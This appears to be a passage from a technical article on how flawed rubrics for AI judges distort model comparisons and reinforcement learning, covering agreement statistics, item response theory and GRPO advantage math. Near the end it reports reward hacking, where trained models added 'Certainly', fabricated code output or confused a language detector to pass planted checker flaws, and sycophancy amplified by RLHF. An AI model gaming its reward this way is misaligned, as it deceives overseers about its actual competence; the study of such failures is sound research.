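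Brennan calls this relative error. Absolute error also includes whatever moves everyone's marks together, such as a severe rater or a hard topic. The distinction is the same as that between a response-dependent error and a constant one. In the module's invented writing test, with three prompts and two raters, the standard error is 0.30 for comparing people and 0.35 for judging their level.

*Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2000) applies the theory to a Californian science assessment. Pupils rotated through five stations, with tasks such as identifying a rock or finding out why fish were dying in a lake. Three raters marked each piece of work from 0 to 4.

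| Source of variance | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Differences between pupils | 0.298 |
| Pupils doing better on some tasks than others | 0.493 |
| Raters favouring different pupils | 0.000 |
| Remainder | 0.148 |

The generalizability coefficient, the share of variance that reflects real differences between pupils, was 0.73 with five tasks and three raters. By the same formula, five tasks would give 0.70 with one rater and 0.75 with an unlimited number. Ten tasks with a single rater would give 0.82, so doubling the tasks would raise the coefficient more than adding any number of raters.

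A rubric can also be a facet. Its error then has its own term, which shrinks only as the number of rubrics grows, so with one rubric it is not reduced at all. Brennan notes that most analyses of such assessments treat the rubric as fixed because only one is in use. In Brennan's view, if scores would vary with the rubric, nobody can interpret them properly without understanding the particular rubric used.

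Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, calls it "the problem of one" when a study includes only one condition of a facet. The data can't separate that condition's error from the quality being measured, so the error counts as true score. In the Californian figures, the reliability between two raters marking one task would be about 0.84, because a pupil's knack for that task counts as ability, but one rater's mark on one task has a reliability of only about 0.32 as a measure of ability in science generally. Brennan adds that larger samples and repeated studies don't remove the confounding if each study still includes only one condition of the facet. With a single rubric, how well a response happens to suit that rubric counts as quality in the same way.

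Researchers have begun to apply these methods to model judges. The decomposition in *CyclicJudge* (2026) has terms that shrink with more data and a judge-bias term that shrinks only with more distinct judges. The bias term reaches zero once every judge on a panel has taken part, but it measures each judge's bias relative to the panel's average, so it leaves out any mistake that every judge takes from the rubric.

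### What happens over many prompts

A developer comparing two models usually cares about their average scores over thousands of prompts, and averaging removes some rubric errors. If an author gives the wrong boiling point in one rubric and an unnecessary unit in another, the errors will favour different models on different prompts and tend to cancel. The results from Gerek and colleagues fit this. The three rubrics for a task often ranked its fixes differently, but the rubrics' average ability to separate working fixes from failing ones barely changed, at 0.842, 0.842 and 0.818 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

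Adding prompts reduces the error from an author's slips but not from the author's habits. Suppose that slips make the measured gap between two models wrong by 0.10 on a typical prompt, and that the author also has a habit of giving 2 points out of 10, in one rubric out of ten, for a practical consequence that the prompt didn't request. If one model always adds such remarks and the other never does, but their answers are otherwise equally good, the habit gives the first model an undeserved lead of 0.02, however many prompts there are.

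| Prompts | Error left by slips | Lead from the habit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.02 |
| 20,166 (the medical set of Gunjal and colleagues) | 0.0007 | 0.02 |

With 100 prompts, the false lead is twice the size of the random error left after averaging, and a cautious developer might dismiss it. With 20,166 prompts, the lead is about 28 times the size of that error and looks certain. If both models added the remark equally often, it would raise both averages by the same amount and the comparison would be fair.

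Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, derived the corresponding limit for judges. Anand's study used 350,000 judgments and treated each AI system as the "person" in generalizability theory. As the number of prompts grows, the reliability of a comparison made by one judge approaches

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sj}^2}$$

The numerator is the variance between systems. The second term in the denominator is the variance from judges favouring particular systems. It does not depend on the number of prompts, so extra prompts cannot lift a single judge above a certain ceiling. On the benchmark MT-Bench, this ceiling was 0.600 when the pool of judges included some deliberately weak or outdated ones, and 0.798 with six current models. It rose to 0.986 when judges compared two answers directly, so it depends on the scoring method as well as the judge.

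Anand used one scoring rubric for all the judges, so the study doesn't measure differences between rubric authors. But the same algebra applies to them. If an author's criteria favour some systems over others, that preference adds a term that only more authors, not more prompts, can reduce.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compares AI judges' verdicts with human votes on 23 pairs of AI systems, for which at most 100 human votes per pair were enough to settle on a winner. GPT-6 Luna's verdicts failed to recover the human choice for 16 of the pairs at any sample size tested. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered it for 22 pairs with only 25 verdicts per pair, so its verdicts were less noisy than individual people's votes. The difference between the two judges was mostly bias, which extra verdicts cannot fix.

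Asgari and colleagues' results on RAGTruth, a set of answers that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful to their sources, show how one criterion can cause the same error across prompts. Claude Opus wrote a single list of ten general checks for the whole set. One check forbade conclusions that went beyond what the source directly supports. It failed 21 or 22 of the 40 answers to questions that the annotators had accepted as faithful, because answering from several passages takes some light inference. The ten checks together passed 41.2% of the faithful responses, while the same judge without a rubric passed 80.6%. Grading more responses would make the 41.2% estimate more precise but no closer to the annotators' judgments.

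The coding rubrics may similarly favour fixes that resemble the official one. Gerek and colleagues split the working fixes by whether they were written like the official fix. Across hundreds of tasks, the rubrics separated working fixes from failing ones with a score of 0.872 when the working fixes resembled the official one and 0.763 when they didn't. The author model did not see the official fixes while writing the rubrics, but it was trained after they became public and may have remembered some. The differently written fixes may also have been worse in ways the tests missed. If the rubrics do favour fixes like the official one, a coding system that tends to write such fixes would gain an advantage on task after task.

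The same distinction between random and systematic errors applies in training. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simple training algorithm that averaging over rollouts reduces the effect of random reward noise but cannot remove a systematic bias.

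## Why do the usual checks miss a flawed criterion, and what reveals it?

Developers usually check automated grading by running one judge on the same response several times and counting how often the verdict changes (repeat consistency), or by giving the response to several judges and measuring how closely their scores match (inter-judge agreement). Both checks use the same rubric for every grading. Suppose five judges apply the criterion "States 100 °C" to an answer that gives 100 °C as water's boiling point at 3,000 metres. All five will mark the criterion met every time, so both checks will give a perfect result. They would give the same result if the criterion and the answer both said 90 °C, which is approximately correct.

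Aich and colleagues point out that developers tend to assess rubrics by how much judges agree or by how much models trained on the rubrics improve. Both checks measure reliability, so neither is sensitive to a failure of validity, where a rubric is clear and consistent but measures the wrong thing.

### What an agreement coefficient measures

Judges who pass nearly every response will often agree by chance, so researchers use coefficients that correct for this. Krippendorff's alpha is

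$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where *D_o* is the disagreement between judges on the same response and *D_e* is the disagreement expected if the same scores fell on responses at random. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between answers. In simplified form:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}} + \sigma^2_{\text{judges}}}$$

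Neither formula includes the true quality of an answer. The ICC also rises when a rubric spreads the answers further apart, even if it puts them in the wrong order. The four responses to the boiling question scored 10, 8, 4 and 6 under the sound rubric, and 6, 4, 0 and 10 under the flawed one with "States 100 °C". The variance of the scores is 5 under the sound rubric and 13 under the flawed one. If judge noise had a variance of 1 in both cases, the ICC would be 0.83 and 0.93, respectively.

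The same property makes one of Lin's results easy to misread. Lin sorted the 24 Taiwanese exam questions into four groups of six by how much scoring guidance the examining boards publish.

| Published guidance | ICC | Average gap between highest and lowest judge | Spread of the answers' average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or only an official answer | 0.466 | 0.080 | 0.043 |
| One criterion, two levels | 0.983 | 0.019 | 0.276 |
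| One criterion, three or more levels | 0.953 | 0.092 | 0.221 |
| Two or more criteria | 0.944 | 0.085 | 0.233 |

The judges in the first group had a low ICC because they gave every answer nearly the same mark. They were no further apart than the judges in the last two groups, so Lin warns against concluding that judges disagree more without a rubric. If judge noise has a standard deviation of 0.045, the formula gives an ICC of about 0.48 when the answers' spread is 0.043 and 0.96 when it is 0.221, close to the reported values.

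The groups also contain different questions, and most of those in the first group are free-form writing. In the fairer comparison, Lin removed guidance from the same questions, and reliability fell only when the official answer was removed. No human marked any of the answers, so even an ICC of 0.98 shows only that the judges applied the rubric in the same way, and Lin notes that judges can agree and all be wrong.

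Zhu found a similar problem with KR-20, a coefficient for how consistently the lines of a checklist rank responses. It was 0.5223 for a judge that got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong and 0.5231 for error-free verdicts on the same responses. KR-20 also did not reveal that this judge was lenient, crediting 10.4% of the points that responses had left out and rejecting only 0.1% of those they had included. In simulations with the judge's error rate held fixed, changing only how widely the responses varied in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

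Repeat consistency also doesn't show whether a judge can detect a change in quality. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) distinguishes stability, where a verdict stays the same after edits that don't affect quality, from responsiveness, where it changes after a small edit that does. Seven judges in four domains scored 0.945 for stability and 0.319 for responsiveness. Regrading an unchanged response tests only a weak form of stability.

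### How much agreement comes from sharing a rubric

In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) studied how far agreement depends on the rubric. In their main study, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 graded the output of 32 models on 100 writing tasks. The three judges each did this at 11 settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, for a total of 105,600 gradings. The researchers also developed MERG, a method in which a judge writes down relevant domain knowledge and its own likely biases, then writes a rubric and grades with it.

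The experiment varied how much of the rubric the judges shared, using the output of two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. The figures below are average correlations between pairs of judges.

| What the judges shared | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (each judge wrote its own rubric) | 0.224 | 0.254 | 0.24 |
| Five dimension names (each judge wrote its own criteria) | 0.543 | 0.702 | 0.62 |
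| A full rubric written by Claude | 0.606 | 0.649 | 0.63 |
| A fixed rubric, reused at every temperature | 0.589 | 0.591 | 0.59 |

The five names were Content, Style, Structure, Language and Creativity. Sharing them raised the average correlation by 0.38, which is 62% of the resulting 0.62. Sharing one author's full rubric added almost nothing. The figures for Claude's rubric cover only Gemini and GPT, but the result also holds when that pair is considered separately. Their correlation went from 0.588 to 0.606 on DeepSeek-R1's output and from 0.680 to 0.649 on Qwen3-235B's.

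So a large part of the agreement between judges who share a rubric may arise because the rubric sets what they look at. An author who chose the wrong dimensions would probably produce much of the same agreement, although the experiment didn't test deliberately bad ones.

The size of the effect is uncertain. In the study's main comparison, MERG gave correlations of 0.426 and 0.529 for the same two models, well above the 0.224 and 0.254 in the table. Song and colleagues had no human grades, so they can't tell whether the judges' separate rubrics reflected different but reasonable standards or were erratic. They tested only writing tasks, which leave more room for different standards than a question about a drug dose does.

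One of the paper's examples shows why lower agreement can be an improvement. The task was to write a pitch deck for an education company in China after 2021, and the response proposed a for-profit tutoring business of a kind China had banned in 2021. Using a shared checklist, Gemini gave it 9.9 out of 10 and Claude gave it 9.3. With MERG, agreement fell because Claude and GPT both criticised the plan for ignoring the ban. Claude's score dropped to 6.5 and GPT gave 3.7, while Gemini still gave 9.9.

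A single agreement figure can also hide which interpretation of a rubric the judges used. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam answer that left out a citation. All six raters noticed the omission, but the marking regulation doesn't specify which band applies. One human examiner used a strict band, two used an upper band, and three model judges used a middle one. The judges' apparent agreement with humans therefore depends on which examiner's score the benchmark uses as the reference.

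### Better agreement without better grades

If judges disagree because a criterion is unclear, rewriting it should help. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this with five judges from three companies. They divided each rubric into clauses and identified the ones the judges disagreed on most. An editor model read the cases where the judges disagreed, along with their reasons, and then rewrote those clauses. As a control, the same editor rewrote an equal number of other clauses.

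The results below are for SummEval, a set of news summaries that experts rated. Kendall's tau measures how closely the judges' ranking matches the experts', with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship.

| Rubric | Agreement among judges (alpha) | Agreement with experts (tau) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Contested clauses rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| Other clauses rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |

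Rewriting the contested clauses raised agreement among judges by 0.069 (95% confidence interval 0.046 to 0.092). Their agreement with the experts did not detectably change (−0.007, interval −0.037 to 0.021). Han and Kim think this is because the editor could not know which interpretation of an unclear clause the experts had used, so it might get all the judges to follow a different one. They suggest using disagreement to find unclear wording and human labels to decide what it should mean.

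The edits had no clear effect on either measure in two other datasets, HealthBench and a set of chat responses. On HealthBench, the editor had changed only 5 of 34 criteria, which affected 15% of the graded items, so a real effect would have been hard to detect. The editor and three of the five judges were Claude models, which could have made it unusually easy for those judges to read the editor's wording in the same way.

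Adding judges doesn't solve this problem either. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four model judges and two independent clinicians assessed whether 50 medical answers expressed appropriate uncertainty. All four models were more permissive than the stricter clinician, and combining more of them did not bring their combined judgment closer to the clinicians'. The clinicians agreed only moderately with each other (a chance-corrected agreement of 0.47), so they were an imperfect standard.

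Agreement is more informative when a criterion concerns something a reader can check. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared the same five judges with the same three people on different rubrics. For factual questions about culture, agreement between judges and people was 0.418, or 88% of the agreement among the people (0.474). For two subjective rubrics, it was 58% and 66% of the agreement among the people.

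Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar divide. Their language-model judges agreed most closely with human raters when a criterion described something visible in the text. When a score depended on knowledge the rubric left out, such as how an essay compares with others by English learners, all the judges erred in the same direction. The rubric's author could have caused this by omitting a convention the raters used, but the judges' tendency to avoid top scores could also explain it.

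### Filtering out rollouts on which judges disagree

Some developers use disagreement during training as a sign that a score is unreliable. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, had two judges rate each rollout from 1 to 5 and calculated

$$d = \frac{\text{highest rating} - \text{lowest rating}}{4}$$

If *d* exceeds a threshold, the method replaces the rollout's score with the average of the others in its group. The rollout then has an advantage of zero and doesn't affect the update. With a threshold of 0.30, this happens when the gap is more than 1.2 points.

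The filter removed about 5% of rollouts on medical prompts. Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model, scored 0.307 on HealthBench after training on the plain average of two judges and 0.347 with the filter added. With a different pair of judges, weighted by their confidence, the filter gave 0.364, compared with 0.339 for the best single judge. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the filter led by 0.412 to 0.406, but the difference was not statistically significant.

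The medical gain may be partly due to chance. On a subset of HealthBench, the score was 0.314 with no rollouts removed, 0.273 with 2% removed and 0.330 with 5% removed. There is no obvious reason why removing 2% should lower the score so much, so scores probably vary by several points between training runs.

Even if the filter works as reported, it detects mistakes by individual judges, not errors by the rubric's author. If one judge overlooks a missing explanation and rates a response 5, while the other catches it and gives 2, *d* is 0.75 and the filter removes the rollout. If the rubric wrongly requires 100 °C and a response says 100 °C, both judges rate it 5, *d* is 0, and the response keeps its full reward. Liu and colleagues used the same rubric for every judge, and they say their method doesn't remove biases the judges share.

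The exception is a judge that ignores the rubric. It might score the answer 2 despite the criterion, because water boils at about 90 °C at that altitude. The filter would then remove the rollout, which is better than rewarding it. But training would also lose the correct verdict, because the filter doesn't identify which judge was right. Liu and colleagues raise the same concern about safety problems that only one judge detects.

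### Comparing the rubric with an outside standard

To find an author error, a developer needs a standard that doesn't come from the rubric, such as responses of known quality. Before their experiment, Han and Kim tested each judge on 30 made-up items, half clearly good and half clearly bad. One HealthBench criterion is met only if a response does not ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both marked it as met for a response that consisted entirely of questions. Haiku correctly explained that the response failed but gave the opposite verdict, probably because of the criterion's double-negative wording. Because the two judges agreed, only the known answer exposed the mistake.

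Planted errors, like those of Farrow and colleagues, do the same for missing criteria, but only for mistakes that someone thought to plant.

Judges working without a rubric can find problems that nobody anticipated. Mahmoud and colleagues asked strong judges to compare responses both with and without the rubric. In one medical run, the judges favored one model with the rubric and the other without it on most prompts.

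In the document-checking study by Asgari and colleagues, the model-written rubric was the likely cause of a similar gap, and examining its checks individually pointed to the one that forbade inference.

A gap like this doesn't prove that the author made an error. Rubric-free judges can prefer long or polished answers, and a correct rubric should often disagree with such a judge. A rubric-free judge may also make the same error as the author. If both treat water as boiling at 100 °C everywhere, the comparison won't reveal the mistake.

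A developer can also score responses with one author's rubric, then compare those scores with scores from a held-back rubric that someone else wrote for the same prompts. In the boiling example, the thorough answer that says 100 °C would stand out because it scores much higher with the flawed rubric than with a sound one. Mahmoud and colleagues did something similar when they tested their models on HealthBench, whose physician-written criteria played no part in training. HealthBench also used different prompts, so the test could show whether gains carried over but not which training criterion was wrong.

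Rubric authors often disagree for harmless reasons. In the MERG experiment, the correlation between judges using their own rubrics was only 0.24, so investigating every difference would take a developer a lot of time. The frequent ties on all three medical benchmarks that Farrow and colleagues tested suggest that two authors can also leave out the same thing.

### Finding a wrong criterion as examiners find a wrong answer key

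Exam designers have long used candidates' answers to find bad questions. They calculate each question's difficulty, which is the share of candidates who get it right, and its discrimination, which is how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. They often measure discrimination as the correlation between success on the question and the score on all the other questions. *Assessing student learning in quantum computing* (2026) describes the development of a physics test, with targets of 30% to 90% of students answering each question correctly and a correlation of at least 0.2.

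Item response theory expresses the same idea as a model. The probability that a person of ability *z* gets question *j* right is

$$P_j(z) = F\big(a_j(z - b_j)\big)$$

Here *b_j* is the question's difficulty, the ability at which the probability is one half, and *a_j* is its discrimination. *F* is an S-shaped curve rising from 0 to 1. The table uses the logistic curve, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), for three questions of average difficulty.

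| Question | Weak candidate (*z* = −1) | Average candidate (*z* = 0) | Strong candidate (*z* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good question (*a* = 2) | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| Uninformative question (*a* = 0.2) | 45% | 50% | 55% |
| Wrongly keyed question (*a* = −2) | 88% | 50% | 12% |

On a wrongly keyed question, strong candidates choose the right answer and lose the mark, while weak candidates are more likely to choose the wrong option listed in the key. The question therefore has negative discrimination.

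We can treat each rubric criterion as a question and each response as a candidate. Suppose eight responses to the boiling question get the following marks.

| Number of responses | Temperature stated | Points on the other criteria (out of 6) | Meets "States 100 °C"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90 °C | 6 | no |
| 2 | 90 °C | 4 | no |
| 1 | 90 °C | 1 | no |
| 1 | 100 °C | 4 | yes |
| 2 | 100 °C | 1 | yes |

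Responses that meet the temperature criterion average 2 points on the rest of the rubric, and those that fail it average 4.2. The correlation is −0.53, which should prompt the developer to check the criterion. If the temperature in the criterion were 90 °C, the correlation would be +0.53.

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri et al., 2026) applies this model to rubrics used in training. A small network predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from its text, and the reward is the quality level that best explains all of a rollout's verdicts. However, the method requires every discrimination to be positive, so it can't represent a wrongly keyed criterion. It can give such a criterion a low discrimination, but meeting the criterion still raises the reward. A developer looking for the rubric author's errors would have to drop that restriction or calculate the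 correlations directly.

Yazdani and colleagues report that their method raised the share of criteria met by an average of 1.7 percentage points across four datasets, compared with ordinary weighted scoring. Those criteria come from the same rubrics, so we can't tell from the gain whether the criteria are right.

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) calculates the correlations for test scenarios, not criteria. Across 30 scenarios and seven models, the correlation between models' scores on one scenario and their scores on the others ranged from −0.023 to 0.949, and 23 scenarios exceeded 0.4. The paper takes this as evidence of a sound design. But the same eight-part rubric applies to every scenario, so a mistake in it would affect both sets of scores in every correlation. With seven models, each estimate is also uncertain by roughly 0.4.

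### When criterion statistics fail

The method works only if some responses break the pattern. If every response gives 90 °C, none meets the flawed criterion and there is no correlation to calculate. A criterion that no response meets is worth rechecking, but it may just be hard. Uniform verdicts are common in training. In the experiments of Yazdani and colleagues, 52.3% to 80.5% of criteria got the same verdict for every rollout in a group.

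The method also needs many responses to the same prompt, because a prompt-specific criterion applies only to that prompt. If a criterion were unrelated to the rest of the rubric, chance would typically move the correlation from zero by about 0.38 with 8 responses and about 0.11 with 80. The −0.53 in the example would therefore be weak evidence by itself. A training run can supply 80 responses per prompt, but the policy changes during the run, and its later rollouts may all be alike.

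The correlation reveals a flawed criterion only if the responses also have the right pattern of errors. Of the four responses used earlier, the one that says 100 °C is otherwise complete, with the cause, the cooking time and the unit. The flawed criterion therefore correlates at +0.47 with the rest of the rubric and looks sound.

Another problem is that responses count as strong based on the rest of the rubric. A wrong key stands out in an exam because most of the other keys are right. But when an author misreads the whole request, as with the fluent Spanish writer who gets a beginner's rubric, the criteria agree with one another. Each would correlate well with the rest while rewarding the worse reply.

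Judges can also hide a bad criterion if their overall impression of an answer influences every score. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, had four models compare chatbot answers for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. Most pairs of these supposedly separate scores had correlations above 0.93. Scores on a wrong criterion marked that way would rise and fall with the rest. But these were broad ratings on a five-point scale, and a yes-or-no question about a stated temperature leaves less room for this effect.

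Wrong weights need a different check, because the correlations come from verdicts and a weight doesn't change a verdict. Reading the criteria doesn't help much either. When Aich and colleagues moved weight from essential to inessential criteria and left the text alone, 16 of their 17 signals of rubric quality did not change. The share of the total weight on criteria that the simulated expert panel considered essential did change, falling from 0.72 to as low as 0.08. They also found that merging several criteria into one vague item raises a common signal, the average relevance of the criteria, so a developer who selected rubrics by that signal would end up with worse ones.

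A criterion missing from the rubric produces no verdicts, so its difficulty and discrimination can't be calculated. For example, the false claim about salt changes no marks, so it changes no statistic based on them. Finding the gap requires a judge who grades without the rubric, a second rubric author or a planted error.

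## Why does training exploit a systematic error more than noise?

When a developer only compares models, a mistake in the rubric distorts the comparison but leaves the models unchanged. In training, each update makes high-scoring responses more likely, so if the mistake raises the score of one kind of response, the policy will produce more of that kind. A judge's random slips can move scores by just as much, but they favour different responses each time.

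### One update with the wrong temperature

Suppose the policy samples eight rollouts for the boiling question, and the rubric's temperature criterion is "States 100 °C". All eight give the cause, the cooking time and the unit. Seven say 90 °C and score 0.6, and one says 100 °C and scores 1.0. The mean score is 0.65 and the standard deviation is 0.132.

| Rollouts | Score, flawed rubric | Advantage | Score, sound rubric | Advantage |
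|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven that say 90 °C | 0.6 | −0.38 | 1.0 | +0.38 |
| One that says 100 °C | 1.0 | +2.65 | 0.6 | −2.65 |

The flawed criterion reverses the update and leaves its strength unchanged.

Giving the criterion a smaller weight wouldn't help here, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. When one rollout in a group of *n* scores differently and the others all score the same, its advantage is always √(*n* − 1) in size. That is 2.65 for a group of 8 and 3.87 for a group of 16, whether the criterion is worth four points or one. In a real group, the rollouts also differ in other ways, which dilutes a small error. A variant called Dr. GRPO skips the division, so the 100 °C rollout would get +0.35 from a four-point criterion and about +0.09 from a one-point criterion.

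Now suppose the rubric is sound, all eight rollouts leave out the cooking time, and the judge mistakenly credits one of them with including it. That rollout scores 1.0 and the others 0.8, so it also gets an advantage of +2.65. The update makes everything in that response more likely, including its phrasing, but the judge's next mistake will affect a different response.

Suppose a phrase appears in one of the eight rollouts at each update. When the judge makes a random error, that rollout has a one-in-eight chance of a +2.65 push and a seven-in-eight chance of a −0.38 push, which averages to zero. Over 100 updates, these pushes typically add up to about 10 in one direction or the other. If the rubric instead rewards the answer 100 °C, and one rollout in eight gives that answer at each update, the pushes add up to 265 over 100 updates.

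The push toward 100 °C weakens as more rollouts give that answer. When four of the eight rollouts answer 100 °C, each of the four gets +1.00, and when seven do, each of the seven gets +0.38. Once all eight do, their scores are equal and the update is zero. By then the policy has learned the wrong answer, and the rubric provides nothing to reverse it.

### What noise does to the learning signal

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, worked out what independent verdict errors do to GRPO when each response simply passes or fails. Let *ρ*⁺ be the share of wrong responses that the judge passes and *ρ*⁻ the share of correct responses that it fails. The expected reward is

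$$\mathbb{E}[\text{observed}] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\cdot\text{true}$$

Subtracting the group's mean removes the first term and leaves the true difference between responses, multiplied by 1 − *ρ*⁺ − *ρ*⁻. If the judge passes 10% of wrong responses and fails 20% of correct ones, the factor is 0.7. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales this difference, but correct responses still score higher on average. If the two error rates add up to 1, the verdicts carry no information, and if they add up to more than 1, training favors wrong responses.

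The same formula shows how an author error differs from noise. An accurate judge applying the criterion "States 100 °C" fails every response with the right temperature and passes those that say 100 °C. Both error rates are 1, so the factor is −1. If the judge also reverses 10% of its verdicts at random, the factor is −0.8. Judge noise therefore slows the learning of wrong and right answers alike.

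El Mansouri and colleagues prove that noise still lowers the success rate at which training settles when GRPO penalizes drift from the reference copy. For a model that starts with 20% correct answers and a penalty weight of 0.5, their equations give a final rate of nearly 100% without errors and about 84% with the error rates above. They also prove that the policy trained with noise always stays better than the reference copy if the two error rates add up to less than 1. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards, note that an analysis without the penalty predicts only slower learning.

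### Why more rollouts don't remove a bias

Timor and colleagues proved their result about systematic bias for REINFORCE, an older algorithm than GRPO that weights each response by its reward without dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training follows a gradient, the direction in which changing the model would raise the expected reward fastest, and the algorithm estimates it from *K* rollouts. Let *B*(*θ*) be the average rubric error over the responses that a model with parameters *θ* produces. The expected squared error of the estimated gradient is

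$$\frac{V}{K} + \lVert \nabla B(\theta) \rVert^2$$

where *V* is the variance of an estimate from one rollout. Random reward noise adds only to *V*, so more rollouts reduce its effect. They do nothing to the second term, which measures how fast the average error would change if the model changed.

If a rubric takes 0.4 from every response, *B* is −0.4 whatever the model does, and its gradient is zero. With "States 100 °C", however, responses that say 100 °C score 0.4 too much and responses that say 90 °C score 0.4 too little. If the policy says 100 °C with probability *p*, and the responses are otherwise complete, then

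$$B = 0.4p - 0.4(1-p) = 0.8p - 0.4$$

The average error rises at a rate of 0.8 as *p* increases. True quality falls at a rate of 0.4, because the sound rubric gives 0.6 to the wrong answer and 1.0 to the right one. The two rates sum to +0.4, so training moves toward the wrong answer. Sampling more rollouts would only make the estimate of that +0.4 more precise.

Nobody has yet proved an equivalent result for GRPO. Gupta and Joshi say the largest gap in the field is the lack of a theory of response-dependent errors in group-relative training. The worked update suggests that GRPO has the same problem, because subtracting the group mean removes only the part of an error that all the rollouts share.

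### A controlled test of the two kinds of error

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic errors. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check perfectly, and planted errors in the checking program. The table shows the share of new sums that the trained models answered correctly. Before training, OLMo3-7B answered 16.2% correctly and Qwen3-1.7B answered 20.6%.

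| Planted error | OLMo3-7B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 85.6% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| Rejects half of right answers, at random | 80.0% | 84.1% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 93.0% | 85.2% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right one | 54.3% | 69.2% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 54.3% | 64.3% |
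| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 2.0% | 0.6% |

The models lost 6 points or less when the grader accepted a random half of all wrong answers, but 16 to 92 points when the only wrong answers it accepted were those with a particular feature.

The checker that tolerated near misses was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Nearly all rollouts then had the same score, so there was little difference in reward left to train on. The two keywords had different effects because different behaviour came with them. Models rewarded for "Certainly" mostly put the word in front of ordinary arithmetic. Models rewarded for "python" wrote something that looked like code and then made up its output.

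Egashira and colleagues measured this difference by calculating the average advantage that responses with a given feature would have under a perfect checker. They then trained about 60 more models, each with a different three-word phrase that guaranteed a pass. Accuracy collapsed when the phrase was common at the start and associated with worse answers. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the starting model's responses, and the model trained on it ended up repeating its prompt and scored an accuracy of 0.02. "Let me verify" was also associated with slightly worse answers, but it appeared in only 5.9% of responses. It became rarer during training, and accuracy reached 0.89. Phrases associated with better answers usually led to a plateau.

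The checker's initial error rate did not predict the outcome well. Halving the range of accepted near misses, by allowing errors on only one side of the right answer, made the checker accept fewer wrong answers at first but led to worse results. A plausible reason is that training then pushed the answers consistently too high or too low.

Rejecting correct answers did less damage, because a model can often find another way to give the right answer. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. The Qwen model switched to Chinese, while the OLMo model inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both models eventually learned the arithmetic.

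Consistency also mattered. When the checker accepted "python" answers only half the time, the models didn't exploit the error, and training was nearly as good as with a perfect checker. This is a problem for rubrics because an accurate judge applies a wrong criterion every time, which gives the policy a clearer signal than an erratic judge would.

This setting is simpler than rubric-based training. The rewards were pass or fail, and in most runs the checker had a single planted error. A rubric with one bad criterion still rewards the policy for meeting the good ones, so total collapse seems less likely with rubrics.

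### When training amplifies a behaviour

A flawed criterion doesn't guarantee that the policy will learn the behaviour it rewards. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the exact condition under which it will, for an idealised form of training. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward comes from a model that predicts which answers people prefer. Sycophancy is agreement with a user's mistaken belief. The condition applies to any behaviour and any fixed reward, including a rubric score.

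Suppose training finds the best trade-off between a high reward and staying close to the starting model. It then multiplies the starting probability of each response with reward *r* by *e*^(*λr*) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here *λ* is the strength of the optimisation, which is higher when the penalty for drifting is lower. If a behaviour appears in a share *p* of the starting model's responses, its share changes by

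$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where *m*₁ is the average of *e*^(*λr*) over responses with the behaviour, *m*₀ is the average over responses without it, and *Z* is the average over all responses. The behaviour spreads if *m*₁ is greater than *m*₀. When optimisation is weak, this just means that responses with the behaviour have a higher average reward.

In the boiling example, responses that give the wrong answer, 100 °C, score 1.0 and the others score 0.6, so training makes that answer more common. How fast this happens depends on how common the answer was initially.

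| Optimisation strength *λ* | 100 °C starts at 12.5% | 100 °C starts at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 51% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 89% | 5% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 75% |

If the starting model never says 100 °C, *p* is zero and the share stays at zero.

A behaviour can also become rarer at first and spread later. Suppose 90% of the responses that say 100 °C meet only the temperature and unit criteria, scoring 0.5, and the other 10% are complete and score 1.0. Their average is 0.55, below the 0.6 of the complete responses that say 90 °C. With *λ* = 1, the share of responses that say 100 °C falls slightly, from 12.5% to 12.1%. With *λ* = 10, it rises to 45%, because the exponential gives most of the weight in this group to the few complete responses. A developer who checked the policy early in training would see no harm from the flawed criterion.

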